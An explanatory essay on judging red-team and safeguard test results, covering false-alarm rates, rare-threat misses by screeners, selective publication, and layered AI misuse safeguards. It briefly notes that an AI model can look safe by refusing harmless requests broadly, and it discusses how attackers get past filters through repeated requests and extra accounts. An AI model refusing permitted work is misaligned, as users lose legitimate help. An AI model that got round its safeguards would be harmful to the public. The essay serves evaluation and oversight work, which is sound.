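Suppose a company receives a million orders, ten of them malicious. Its safeguard catches 90 percent of malicious orders and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. It will flag nine of the ten malicious orders and about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so only about one in 1,100 flagged orders is malicious.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio:

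odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (catch rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The odds that an order is malicious start at about 1 to 100,000. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.90/0.01, or 90, which raises them to 90 to 100,000, or about 1 to 1,100. The flag is strong evidence, but malicious orders are so rare that a flagged order is still almost certainly harmless.

A red team would not notice this. If testers placed 100 hostile orders, the safeguard would flag about 90, and every flag would be correct. The table shows results for the same safeguard at different base rates.

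| Malicious orders per million | Real threats flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09 percent |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8 percent |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48 percent |
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99 percent |

A better catch rate would hardly help the company in the first row. Even if it caught all ten malicious orders, only ten of its 10,010 flags would be correct. To make half its flags correct, it would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to about nine in a million.

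A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. If staff review every flagged order, and they also catch 90 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly stop 1 percent of the harmless ones, they will stop about eight malicious orders and 100 harmless ones. About one stopped order in 13 is then malicious. But the company now catches 81 percent of malicious orders instead of 90. The calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if the staff rely on the same information as the software.

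The figure of ten in a million is invented, and a real one would be hard to get. DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall wrote in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (2017) that it was unknown how many DNA orders companies flagged for further screening or referred to the authorities.

### Why a miss rate needs a false-alarm rate

A warehouse gate welded shut would get a perfect score on a test that reports only misses, even though it would also block legitimate traffic. Real safeguards can have a milder form of this problem. Suppose the company's software gives each order a suspicion score and flags every order above a threshold that staff can adjust.

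| Setting | Malicious orders caught | Harmless orders flagged | Flags per million orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99 percent | 10 percent | About 100,000 |
| Medium | 90 percent | 1 percent | About 10,000 |
| Lenient | 70 percent | 0.1 percent | About 1,000 |

The software is equally good at telling malicious orders from harmless ones in all three rows. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, separates this ability, the sensitivity, from the criterion, which is the amount of evidence needed to raise an alarm. The usual measure of sensitivity, as Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, explains, is

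d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In each row d′ is about 3.6, so only the criterion differs.

A red team that tested the strict setting would report a miss rate of 1 percent, and one that tested the lenient setting would report 30 percent. If the company advertised the strict setting's catch rate alongside the lenient setting's false-alarm rate, it would be claiming a combination that neither setting achieves. Both rates have to come from the same threshold, staffing and time limits. This also applies to an AI model, which can score well against a red team by refusing so broadly that it rejects harmless requests too.

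The false-alarm rate is usually easier to measure than the miss rate. Because nearly all ordinary orders are harmless, the share of them that the safeguard flags is almost exactly the false-alarm rate. The company can count these flags without testers, but it needs to record why it stopped each order. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, could not calculate a false-alarm rate for a European airport because the system gave only the total number of rejected bags. Many of those bags were correctly rejected for breaking other rules, such as the limits on liquids.

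### What false alarms cost DNA companies

Someone has to review each flag, and DNA companies say this is expensive. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019) describes the work at Twist Bioscience, a large manufacturer. Commercial software for checking customers still produced many false alarms that staff had to review by hand, which limited how much the company could save on labour when accepting new customers. Interpreting the flags on DNA sequences generally took someone with a PhD in bioinformatics. As the price of DNA fell, the fairly fixed cost of screening became a larger part of what customers paid.

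DiEuliis and colleagues, who did not work for a DNA company, gave a similar account. Most of the cost of sequence screening came from ambiguous orders that a highly trained person had to assess. Much of the ambiguity arose because companies compared orders with entire pathogen genomes, which include genes for routine functions and stretches of unknown function. Companies that screened risked losing business to those that didn't.

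Neither source gives a cost per order, and screening software has changed since 2019, but a rough calculation suggests the complaint is plausible. If a review takes half an hour, the medium setting in the table requires 5,000 hours of expert work per million orders, or nearly three full-time employees for a year, to find nine malicious orders. The strict setting requires 50,000 hours and finds, on average, one more.

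A company under price pressure has a reason to loosen its threshold after passing a test. A judge should ask whether the company could afford to run the tested settings every day.

### People miss more when threats are rare

Reviewers who see 1,100 harmless flags for every real one may also get worse at recognising the real one. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues studied this problem in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), which prompted hundreds of other studies.

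Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* gives Wolfe's account of one of his experiments, in which volunteers from the general public looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. The same 20 threats appeared among 40 bags in one condition and among 1,000 bags in the other. The volunteers missed about 20 percent of the threats when they were common and about 40 percent when they were rare.

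Wolfe's team then tried a version with radiologists at a Boston hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 breast scans, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload, one or two a week. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers, whereas a group of radiologists who read all 100 scans in a single session missed 12 percent. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because a special session also differs from clinical work in other ways, such as the readers knowing they are in a study. The slow insertion is still a good model for a covert test, because it barely changed how often the staff saw a cancer.

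Professional airport screeners show the same pattern. Buser had 71 of them inspect simulated baggage in two one-hour sessions, several weeks apart. Half the bags contained a gun, knife or explosive device in one session, and one in eight did in the other. When threats were rarer, the screeners caught a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. Buser had told them how common the threats would be, yet the gap in false alarms between the sessions widened after the first 20 minutes. This suggests that the screeners responded more to what they saw than to what they had been told.

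*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same effect. People searching for rarer targets became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because weak results went unpublished, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The effect was also larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, so laboratory studies may overstate it for workplaces where people rarely find out.

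Few of these experiments used targets as rare as real threats. Most of their low rates were between 2 and 5 percent, while Caruso and colleagues put the rate at airports well below 1 percent. Mitroff and Biggs got closer in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using millions of searches from an airport-screening game. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players spotted these items only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players were not trained screeners, so the exact figures may not apply to airports.

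A red-team exercise that plants many items in a short time can therefore understate how often screeners miss threats in ordinary work. If Wolfe's volunteers had been working at a checkpoint, a test with threats in half the bags would have put their miss rate at 20 percent, half of what it was when threats were rare. Frequent threats also raise false alarms, so combining the miss rate from such a test with the false-alarm rate from an ordinary shift would make screeners look more accurate than they are in either setting. Software that applies fixed rules doesn't have this problem, but the people who review its flags do.

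Screeners can miss threats for reasons other than rarity. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites ABC's report of a failure rate of about 95 percent at US airports as an example of how often screeners miss rare threats. But Roth told Congress that technology and procedures had also failed, and more alert screeners could not have fixed those failures.

### Artificial threat images

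Many airports try to counter the effect by making threats seem less rare. Their X-ray machines insert prerecorded images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags, a practice called threat image projection. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the inserted image. Airports also use the results to measure performance, and EU rules require extra training for screeners who score too low.

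This produces far more data than covert testing. Over four years, the airport that Buser and colleagues studied recorded about 1.2 million inserted images, compared with 1,184 covert tests in which the same kind of screening was tested with real prohibited items. Screeners who did better on the inserted images were also more likely to catch the real items, so the images are useful for comparing screeners.

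Inserted images are less useful for estimating the miss rate. Screeners caught 79 percent of the real items, a lower rate than for the inserted images, probably in part because some inserted images look artificial and are easy to spot. Screeners at another airport had judged about a third of them unrealistic. The catch rate on inserted images also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just learned to recognise the images.

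Inserting images can improve detection as well as measure it, but the benefit may be narrow. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a T among Ls, with a T in one display in ten. The students missed fewer Ts when the researchers added 50 extra displays and revealed the answer after each one. For about half the students, every extra display contained a T, and the researchers scattered these displays through the task. The other students saw a single block of extra displays, half of which contained a T. Both versions helped about equally. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the extra displays helped most with the letter that appeared in them more often.

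If screeners respond in the same way, inserted images of familiar weapons will do little to help them find an unfamiliar one. A red team that uses items similar to those in the airport's image library would then measure a lower miss rate than one that uses unfamiliar items. The judge should ask how closely the test items resembled the images in the library.

Better detection may also bring more false alarms. *Individual differences* reports that of the seven ways Wolfe's team tried to reduce misses of rare targets, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, though their students made hardly any false alarms to begin with. Luggage is more ambiguous than letters, so an airport should expect some increase in false alarms.

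### The four terms of risk

Even a miss rate from realistic conditions is only one part of a risk estimate. The expected harm in a year is

attempts × chance of passing the safeguard × chance of completing the remaining steps × harm if completed

A red-team exercise estimates the second term. The third term covers everything the adversary still has to do afterwards, so it accounts for the difference between having access to a dangerous material and being able to use it.

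The table gives three invented cases with the same miss rate of 95 percent.

| | Pilfering from a warehouse | Fraud against a company | An attempt at mass harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 2 | 0.01 (one a century) |
| Chance of passing | 95 percent | 95 percent | 95 percent |
| Chance of completing the rest | 80 percent | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| Harm if completed | $500 | $200,000 | $1 trillion |
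| Expected harm per year | $76,000 | $38,000 | $95 million |

Halving the miss rate would halve the expected harm in every column, if nothing else changed. That would be worth $19,000 a year to the company facing fraud and $47.5 million to the society facing mass harm. The same red-team result can therefore justify very different spending.

More evidence would help with the first and third terms in the table's last column, which are little more than guesses. If the chance of completing the remaining steps were 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the expected harm would fall from $95 million to $950,000. The interval for the MIT test of DNA companies ran from 82 to 99 percent, so replacing one end with the other would change the expected harm by a factor of only 1.2. Ordering from another hundred companies would narrow that interval but leave the other terms just as uncertain.

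The third term has to be the chance of completion among adversaries who get past the safeguard. They may differ from those it stops, so an analyst who estimates the terms separately can get the wrong answer. Suppose 90 of 100 adversaries are clumsy, with a 5 percent chance of passing the safeguard and a 1 percent chance of completing the rest of the attack if they do. The other ten are skilled, with chances of 80 and 50 percent. Multiplying the group's averages predicts 0.7 completed attacks, but the expected number is about four, nearly all by the skilled adversaries.

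The first two terms must also use the same unit. Diggans and Leproust discuss "venue shopping", in which a buyer tries several companies until one accepts the order. If each company independently stops 90 percent of such orders, a buyer who tries ten has a 65 percent chance of success. The analyst can count ten attempts with a 10 percent chance each, or one buyer with a 65 percent chance, but must not combine the number of buyers with the chance of passing a single company. The industry consortium's members alert one another to orders that cause significant concern, which should lower the buyer's chances at the later companies.

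### Whether safeguards deter attempts

A safeguard may also reduce the number of attempts. Schneier's view that screeners need only a decent chance of catching a weapon depends on this. Someone who weighs the odds will make an attempt only if

chance of passing × gain from success > chance of being caught × cost of being caught

If getting caught would harm this person four times as much as success would benefit them, the attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of passing exceeds 80 percent. A checkpoint that misses 60 percent of weapons would therefore deter them despite performing badly in tests, but one that misses 95 percent would not.

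Deterrence is weaker when failure has few consequences for the adversary, as when a DNA company only refuses an order. The threat of a report to the police strengthens deterrence, but DiEuliis and colleagues noted that many countries had no appropriate authority to receive one. Deterrence also doesn't work on someone who doesn't mind being caught. If a deterred buyer turns to a company that doesn't screen, the first company sees fewer attempts, but the public is no safer.

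People respond to what they believe the miss rate is, so publishing a bad result could encourage attempts, but it could also force the owner to fix the safeguard. Suppose publication raises the number of attempts by half, and the repairs that follow cut the miss rate from 95 to 40 percent. Successful attempts would fall by more than a third, whereas without the repairs they would rise by half.

There is little evidence for either effect. DiEuliis and colleagues wrote that studies were still needed on whether screening deters malicious buyers. Discouraged attempts leave no record, and the number of people caught is a poor guide to how many tried. If a checkpoint catches five attackers in a year, a miss rate of 95 percent implies about 100 attempts. But the interval from the airport tests was 88 to 99 percent, so the number could be anywhere from about 40 to 500, even assuming that real attackers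 get through as often as the auditors did.

Malicious orders are so rare that deterrence is hard to detect even with perfect records. Suppose the company with ten malicious orders per million announces stricter checks, and the next million orders include only five. Chance alone would produce a count that low about one time in 15, so the company could not be confident that the announcement had deterred anyone.

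## What the published report includes and leaves out

Someone outside the exercise can do these calculations only with the figures that testers, owners or journalists have made public. If those people choose which results to release, the public record can mislead even when every number in it is correct.

### Twenty campaigns and two published results

Suppose twenty teams each run one campaign against a different safeguard. The safeguards are equally sound, and each campaign has a 10 percent chance of getting past its safeguard, so about two teams succeed. If only those two publish, every published campaign got past its safeguard, a miss rate of 100 percent.

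Developers can also distort the record in the other direction. Suppose twenty developers each have a weak safeguard that a red-team campaign beats 90 percent of the time. About two of the twenty campaigns will fail, and if only those two are published, the record will show no successful attacks.

| | Sound safeguards, only successes published | Weak safeguards, only null results published |
|---|---|---|
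| Campaigns run | 20 | 20 |
| Campaigns that got through | 2 | 18 |
| Campaigns published | 2 | 2 |
| Miss rate in the public record | 100 percent | 0 percent |
| True miss rate | 10 percent | 90 percent |

Some conclusions hold despite this kind of selection. A genuine success still proves that the tested safeguard can be bypassed, however many other teams failed elsewhere. And if a developer ran only one campaign, its null result is equally informative about its own safeguard whether or not every other developer published too.

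The null result loses most of its value if the developer could run several campaigns and publish the best one. With the success rates above, a single null result is nine times as likely with a sound safeguard as with a weak one. But a developer with a weak safeguard who runs five independent campaigns has a 41 percent chance of at least one null result, and the likelihood ratio drops to about 2.4. With twenty campaigns it is only 1.1. A reader therefore needs to know how many campaigns the developer ran as well as how the published one ended.

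### Signs of selection

Striking results reach the public more easily than dull ones. The security analyst Micah Zenko writes in *How Not to Red Team* that the airport count of 67 in 70 "was never supposed to be made public". A count of 5 in 70 would probably not have leaked. A dramatic public result is reason for suspicion when the same testers' routine results are not public. Roth's office had carried out several covert audits of airport screening, so the leaked count could have been the worst of them. Roth's testimony to Congress makes that less likely, because he said that tests of certain systems had shown no improvement despite billions of dollars in spending.

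Readers can easily spot when a report leaves out the number of attempts. "Testers found six ways through" could describe ten attempts or ten thousand, and phrases such as "in some cases" often appear where a number should be.

Testers can also inflate a miss rate by stopping at a convenient point. Suppose a gate misses 20 percent of testers, and each exercise ends at the first miss. Some exercises will report one miss in one attempt and others one in seven, but the average reported rate will be about 40 percent. An owner who wants a clean record could stop after three testers, since this gate would catch all three about half the time. Readers should check how many attempts the testers originally planned and question an unusual total that the report doesn't explain, especially if the last attempt got past the gate. Stopping at the first miss is legitimate if the testers disclose it, because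 a statistician can then allow for it.

If a safeguard misses 8 of 100 attempts, an owner who had hoped for a miss rate of at most 5 percent can announce that the standard was 10 percent. Readers should be wary of a pass mark just above the result if no document from before the test records it. An owner can also change the definition of failure after the test. The same 38 DNA orders contained either no misses or 36, depending on the rule used to count them.

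The owner sometimes changes the safeguard between the test and publication, so the published miss rate may describe a filter that nobody uses any more, or a strict setting that customers never get. The usual signs are a missing version number or test date, or an assurance that the owner has fixed the faults, with no new test to confirm it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with AI models. A developer who reports only tests run with the safeguards on makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got past them.

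Finally, the sponsor may control what gets published. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, and Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. A reader should find out who paid for an exercise and whether the testers could publish without the sponsor's consent. Many reports name the sponsor but omit whether its consent was required, which matters more.

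None of these signs proves that anyone hid anything, because authors also omit figures through carelessness. But a reader should treat a missing figure as unknown rather than assume it was favourable.

### Nine public AI documents

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, covering models from GPT-4 and Llama 2 to Claude Opus 4, to see what AI developers disclose. Only one measure in the nine documents came with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate (the share of trials with a harmful result). None of the documents reported the dependence between trials, so readers could not tell how strongly related prompts tended to give the same result.

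Kaur calls the review preliminary, and the newest of the nine documents dates from May 2025. So the finding is good evidence about how the big developers reported their tests between 2023 and early 2025, but not about their current practice.

The only complete measure is almost certainly the Claude 2 model card's count of 4 prompts in 328. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, so those 4 prompts could have produced from 4 to 20 harmful answers.

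The card's only clue to the total is that, for one of the four prompts, the attack worked in about half of the sampled answers. If that means two or three of the five, there were between 5 and 18 harmful answers in total, or 0.3 to 1.1 percent of all answers. Anthropic could have removed this uncertainty by publishing the number of harmful answers for each prompt, which would also have shown the dependence that Kaur found missing.

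A report should give both the rate per answer and the rate per prompt. The rate per answer, which Kaur prefers, is right for someone who asks once. A determined adversary will ask again after a refusal, so the rate per prompt, 1.2 percent over five tries, is more accurate in that case.

### When unpublished evidence changes a judgement

Omissions matter most when the missing material would have changed the reader's mind. For example, in October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report using the company's internal version. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

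Despite the examples, METR's best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But a reader of the public version who trusted that conclusion because of the monitoring would have done so for the wrong reason, and might have kept trusting it after the models became more capable. The reviewers also saw only what Anthropic had put in its internal report, so they too had a selection of the evidence, though a larger one.

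The published version of a second part of the same risk report also left out some of the private version's uncertainty. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

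The public wording was not false, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the wording still hid how close the estimate was to the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A red-team report can mislead in the same way. If the estimated miss rate is 4.9 percent, "below the 5 percent limit" is true, but if the interval runs from 3 to 8 percent, the report should include that too.

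### What can stay private

Outsiders can check a result only if they know how the testers got it, but a full account of a successful attack would help future attackers. The conflict is limited, because most of what outsiders need to know is of little use to an attacker.

The testers can keep secret how they passed the safeguard, including the items, the prompts and the order of events. They may also have to withhold a breakdown by route, since an intruder who saw that every miss happened at one entrance would know where to go. The following facts must be public for the result to count as evidence.

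| Fact | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts and their outcomes | To calculate a miss rate and its margin of error |
| Definition of failure | To know what the testers counted |
| Testers' skill and inside knowledge | To compare the testers with the threat model |
| Hours spent | To distinguish a serious null result from a brief one |
| Version and settings of the safeguard | To know whether the result applies to the one in use |
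| Funding and control over publication | To judge whether other results may be missing |

In the airport tests, different sources released different items on this list. Roth told Congress who the testers were and what kinds of failure they found, but kept the counts classified. ABC News published the count but apparently misidentified the testers. Readers needed both accounts to interpret either one, but for months the public had only ABC's.

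Publishing a high miss rate can tempt adversaries. The owner can reduce this danger by fixing the fault before publishing, as long as the report includes the date of the test and what has changed since.

Owners can also use safety as an excuse to withhold information. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found the methods and results of many biological risk evaluations very opaque, and said that dangerous information was unlikely to be the full reason. The number of hours the testers worked, for example, probably wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. An owner who withholds one of the facts in the table on safety grounds should explain how an attacker could use it.

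### Confidential review by a third party

When details are too dangerous to publish, an outside reviewer can read them in confidence and publish a judgement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this reasoning for sharing internal information with METR and others. Some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so evaluators read it privately and then publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic adds that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

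Readers can use an outside review of a redacted report only if the reviewer discloses the review's terms. Anthropic supplied drafts both with and without the redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what the public version would omit. For a later review, of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had access to five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, includes a redaction statement that is a useful model. It states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions.

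Anthropic had the right to redact the October 2026 review or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed this and reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. For the November review, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

A company's power to block unfavourable reviews is a problem even when the company doesn't use it, because outsiders can't tell how many reviews are missing. The published reviews then resemble the null results of the twenty developers. The October review was critical, so Anthropic did not block everything it disliked. A reviewer could remove the remaining doubt by announcing each review when it begins, so readers would notice if one never appeared.

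Anthropic has since loosened its terms. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the AI companies socially, and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and Anthropic's loss of its veto answers part of the objection. But Anthropic can still end METR's access, so a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism.

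The best reply to this criticism is to publish more of the evidence. Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders who see only a verdict cannot tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. If they can see the evidence and methods, they can judge the evaluator as well as the company. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and METR withheld its prompts in that investigation. Confidential review works best when it covers only the few details that are unsafe to publish and everything else is public.

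### Four reporting standards

Several groups have proposed rules for what an AI safety report should contain. The rules overlap less than one might expect because each set addresses a different question.

| Standard | What it covers | What developers should report | Question it helps most with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute's principles (2025) | Safeguards against misuse of AI | What the safeguards must prevent, the evidence that they do, and a plan for reassessment | Is the safeguard good enough? |
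| STREAM (2025) | Chemical and biological benchmark tests | Threat model, test items, scoring, model version, uncertainty, human comparison | Can an outsider interpret the test? |
| GovAI's proposal | Safeguards against biological misuse | Shared benchmarks, false alarms, ease of bypass, results for each major deployment | Which product has the better safeguard? |
| Kaur's template (2026) | Null results from AI red-teaming | Exact counts, trial unit, dependence, testers' success rates against weak and sound targets | How strong is this null result? |

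The AI Security Institute wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess the evidence the developer has gathered. It also sees value in developers publishing their justification, with redactions if necessary. Its five steps don't specify which figures must stay unredacted, so a developer could follow them and still publish a justification without counts.

STREAM is more specific, with 28 criteria that McCaslin and colleagues arrived at after consulting 23 experts. No single test has to meet them all, since some apply only to human graders and others only to automatic ones. Under two unusual and useful criteria, developers should state how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release and whether anyone notably disagreed about what the results meant. If a developer has to omit something dangerous, an independent body should see it and add a statement to the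 report.

STREAM rates the reporting, not the test, so a poor test with a thorough write-up can score well. It covers benchmarks, which use fixed questions, and would need additions to cover red teams that adapt. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. All three predate the standard, so a gap in one means readers lacked information, not that the developer broke a promise.

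*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is unusual in asking for the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts. The organisation also wants separate results for each major deployment, because a company may sell the same model with different safeguards to different customers. GovAI concedes that current evaluations mostly test safeguards on the model itself and neglect access controls and later monitoring.

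Kaur's template has 22 fields to fill in for each model and each category of harm. In one field, which has no equivalent in current practice, the developer should admit if a harm is so rare that no feasible number of clean results could rule it out, and name the other evidence the developer relies on. Kaur says that completing the template mostly means reporting what laboratories already know. That seems optimistic, since measuring how often testers beat weak and sound targets takes extra campaigns.

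Neither STREAM's checklist nor Kaur's template has a field for the red team's skill, hours or funding. A judge who receives a report that meets either standard will still have to ask for all three.

### Pre-registration

Most of these standards work only if the developer commits to some decisions before seeing the results. In pre-registration, the testers deposit a dated plan before they start. Kaur recommends that the plan cover the categories of harm, the smallest rate the test should detect, how the testers will choose their trials, and what result will lead to which decision. Readers can then compare the plan with the report to see whether the pass mark changed or the testing stopped early.

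A public register also shows readers which exercises are missing. If all twenty teams in the earlier example had registered, a reader would see two published successes and eighteen campaigns without a result. The reader could conclude only that the miss rate is between 10 and 100 percent, which is vague but much better than inferring 100 percent from the two published results.

The model comes from medicine. Kaur recounts that regulators once treated the absence of observed harm in small drug trials as evidence of safety. Failures such as thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, led to the modern requirement for sufficiently large trials registered in advance. By the rule of three, if none of 300 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be 1 percent, which would mean 10,000 injuries among a million users. Medical researchers kept running trials but matched their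 claims to the trials' size, and Kaur wants AI developers to do the same.

Publishing the plan for a covert test in advance, as drug trials do, would warn the defenders. The organisers can instead deposit the plan with an outside body that releases it after the test. Testers who adapt as they go cannot list every move in advance, but they can register the number of campaigns, the hours allowed for each and the definition of success.

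Pre-registration leaves other faults untouched. A team can register the wrong testers or an unrealistic scenario and then follow its plan to the letter.

### Follow-up after the test

A report should also say what the owner did about the result, since readers want to know about the safeguard as it is now. Zenko criticises the TSA for failing to follow up, citing a GAO review of the agency's own covert tests. Every six months the testing programme produced recommendations for airport security directors. GAO found that TSA headquarters didn't require the directors to act on them, and didn't track whether they had acted or, if not, why not. TSA officials said the recommendations were only for the directors' consideration.

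Zenko concludes that testing without mandatory repairs is pointless, and that ignoring a red team's findings can be far worse than never testing. This goes a little too far, because some directors may have acted on the recommendations voluntarily. GAO's finding establishes that headquarters couldn't know whether they had. The finding also concerns the TSA's routine programme, and Zenko acknowledges that the results leaked in 2015 led to reforms and retraining. The agency responded to the embarrassing public result and left the routine ones to local discretion, which is another way publication affects what a test achieves.

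GovAI proposes that developers report how they reassess a safeguard when new findings emerge. At minimum, the report on any safeguard should list the faults found, in general terms, with the date of each repair and the result of a new test. The new test should include unfamiliar scenarios, because repeating the old ones may show only that the owner has blocked those attempts.

Retests can also make repairs look more effective than they are. Suppose 100 airports each have a 40 percent chance of missing any test item, and each is tested ten times. By chance alone, the ten airports with the worst results will show an average miss rate of about 67 percent. If the agency retrains the staff at those ten and tests them again, the average will fall to about 40 percent even if the training had no effect. To find out whether the training helped, the agency could retrain staff at five of the ten, chosen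 at random, and retest all ten often enough to compare the two groups.

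## Judging red-team results on AI misuse safeguards

AI developers build safeguards to keep people from using their models for cyberattacks, weapons or other serious harm. They repair and retest these safeguards far more often than airports do theirs. Anthropic changed the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 at least twice in the summer of 2026, once to stop a newly reported attack and once to reduce false alarms. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If a model may be dangerous without safeguards, the argument for releasing it depends on them, and therefore on their red-team results.

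### The layers of protection

Developers usually combine several safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical AI assistant to show how a developer could argue that misuse risk is low. The table follows that example.

| Layer | What it does | What a test of this layer alone leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Filters that might have blocked the answer anyway |
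| Input and output filters | Check each request and answer, and block harmful ones | Whether the model would have refused |
| Account checks | Make customers prove who they are | What a customer can get once inside |
| Monitoring and bans | Suspend, ban or report people who keep making suspicious requests | Harm done before the ban |
| Repairs | Update the model and filters when someone finds a weakness | How long each weakness stays open |

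OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, with trained refusals, filters around the model, and later analysis to find and disrupt people who abuse it.

A tester can't calculate how well a layered safeguard works just from how well each layer works alone. If refusal training and an output filter each stop 90 percent of harmful requests, together they stop 99 percent if their failures are independent, but only 90 percent if the same requests get past both.

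Account bans also affect an attacker's chance of success. Suppose the filters miss 1 percent of harmful requests, and each blocked request has a 20 percent chance of raising a flag on the account. Someone who can make 100 requests without being banned has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If the company closes the account at the third flag, the chance drops to about 14 percent. If that person can open four more accounts, it rises to 52 percent. A red team that tested only the filters would report the same miss rate in all three cases.

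GovAI has sketched how evaluators could combine results for all the layers into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of adversary. Such a level probably can't be an average of the layers' scores, because the value of a ban, for example, depends on how hard it is to get another account.

Some systems have a fallback model that also needs testing. When a filter on Fable 5 detects a sensitive request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post on the later Fable 5.1, notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. Testers should record which model produced each answer, since a harmful answer from the weaker model may do less damage and calls for a different repair.

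### Four kinds of test

Developers and governments test these layers in four main ways.

| Test | What a success shows | What a null result shows | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | The safeguard misses a known attack | It stops these attacks in this form | Whether the developer trained the safeguard on the same prompts |
| Expert campaign | A skilled person can get through in the time spent | These experts failed in these hours | Number of testers, and their record against weak targets |
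| Public bounty | Some outsider can get through | Nobody both succeeded and reported it | Number of serious participants and their hours |
| Automated search | A way through exists at this computing cost | This program failed within its budget | The budget, and whether monitoring would have stopped the search |

A fixed prompt set takes few resources to run and is easy to repeat, so it suits developers checking whether an update has reopened an old weakness. OpenAI used such regression tests to check that GPT-6 Astra resists attacks found in earlier rounds. Results on a fixed set are weak evidence about new attacks. In July 2026 Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 that blocks one reported technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure is good evidence that Anthropic dealt with the technique,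 but it tells us almost nothing about how the filter handles a different one.

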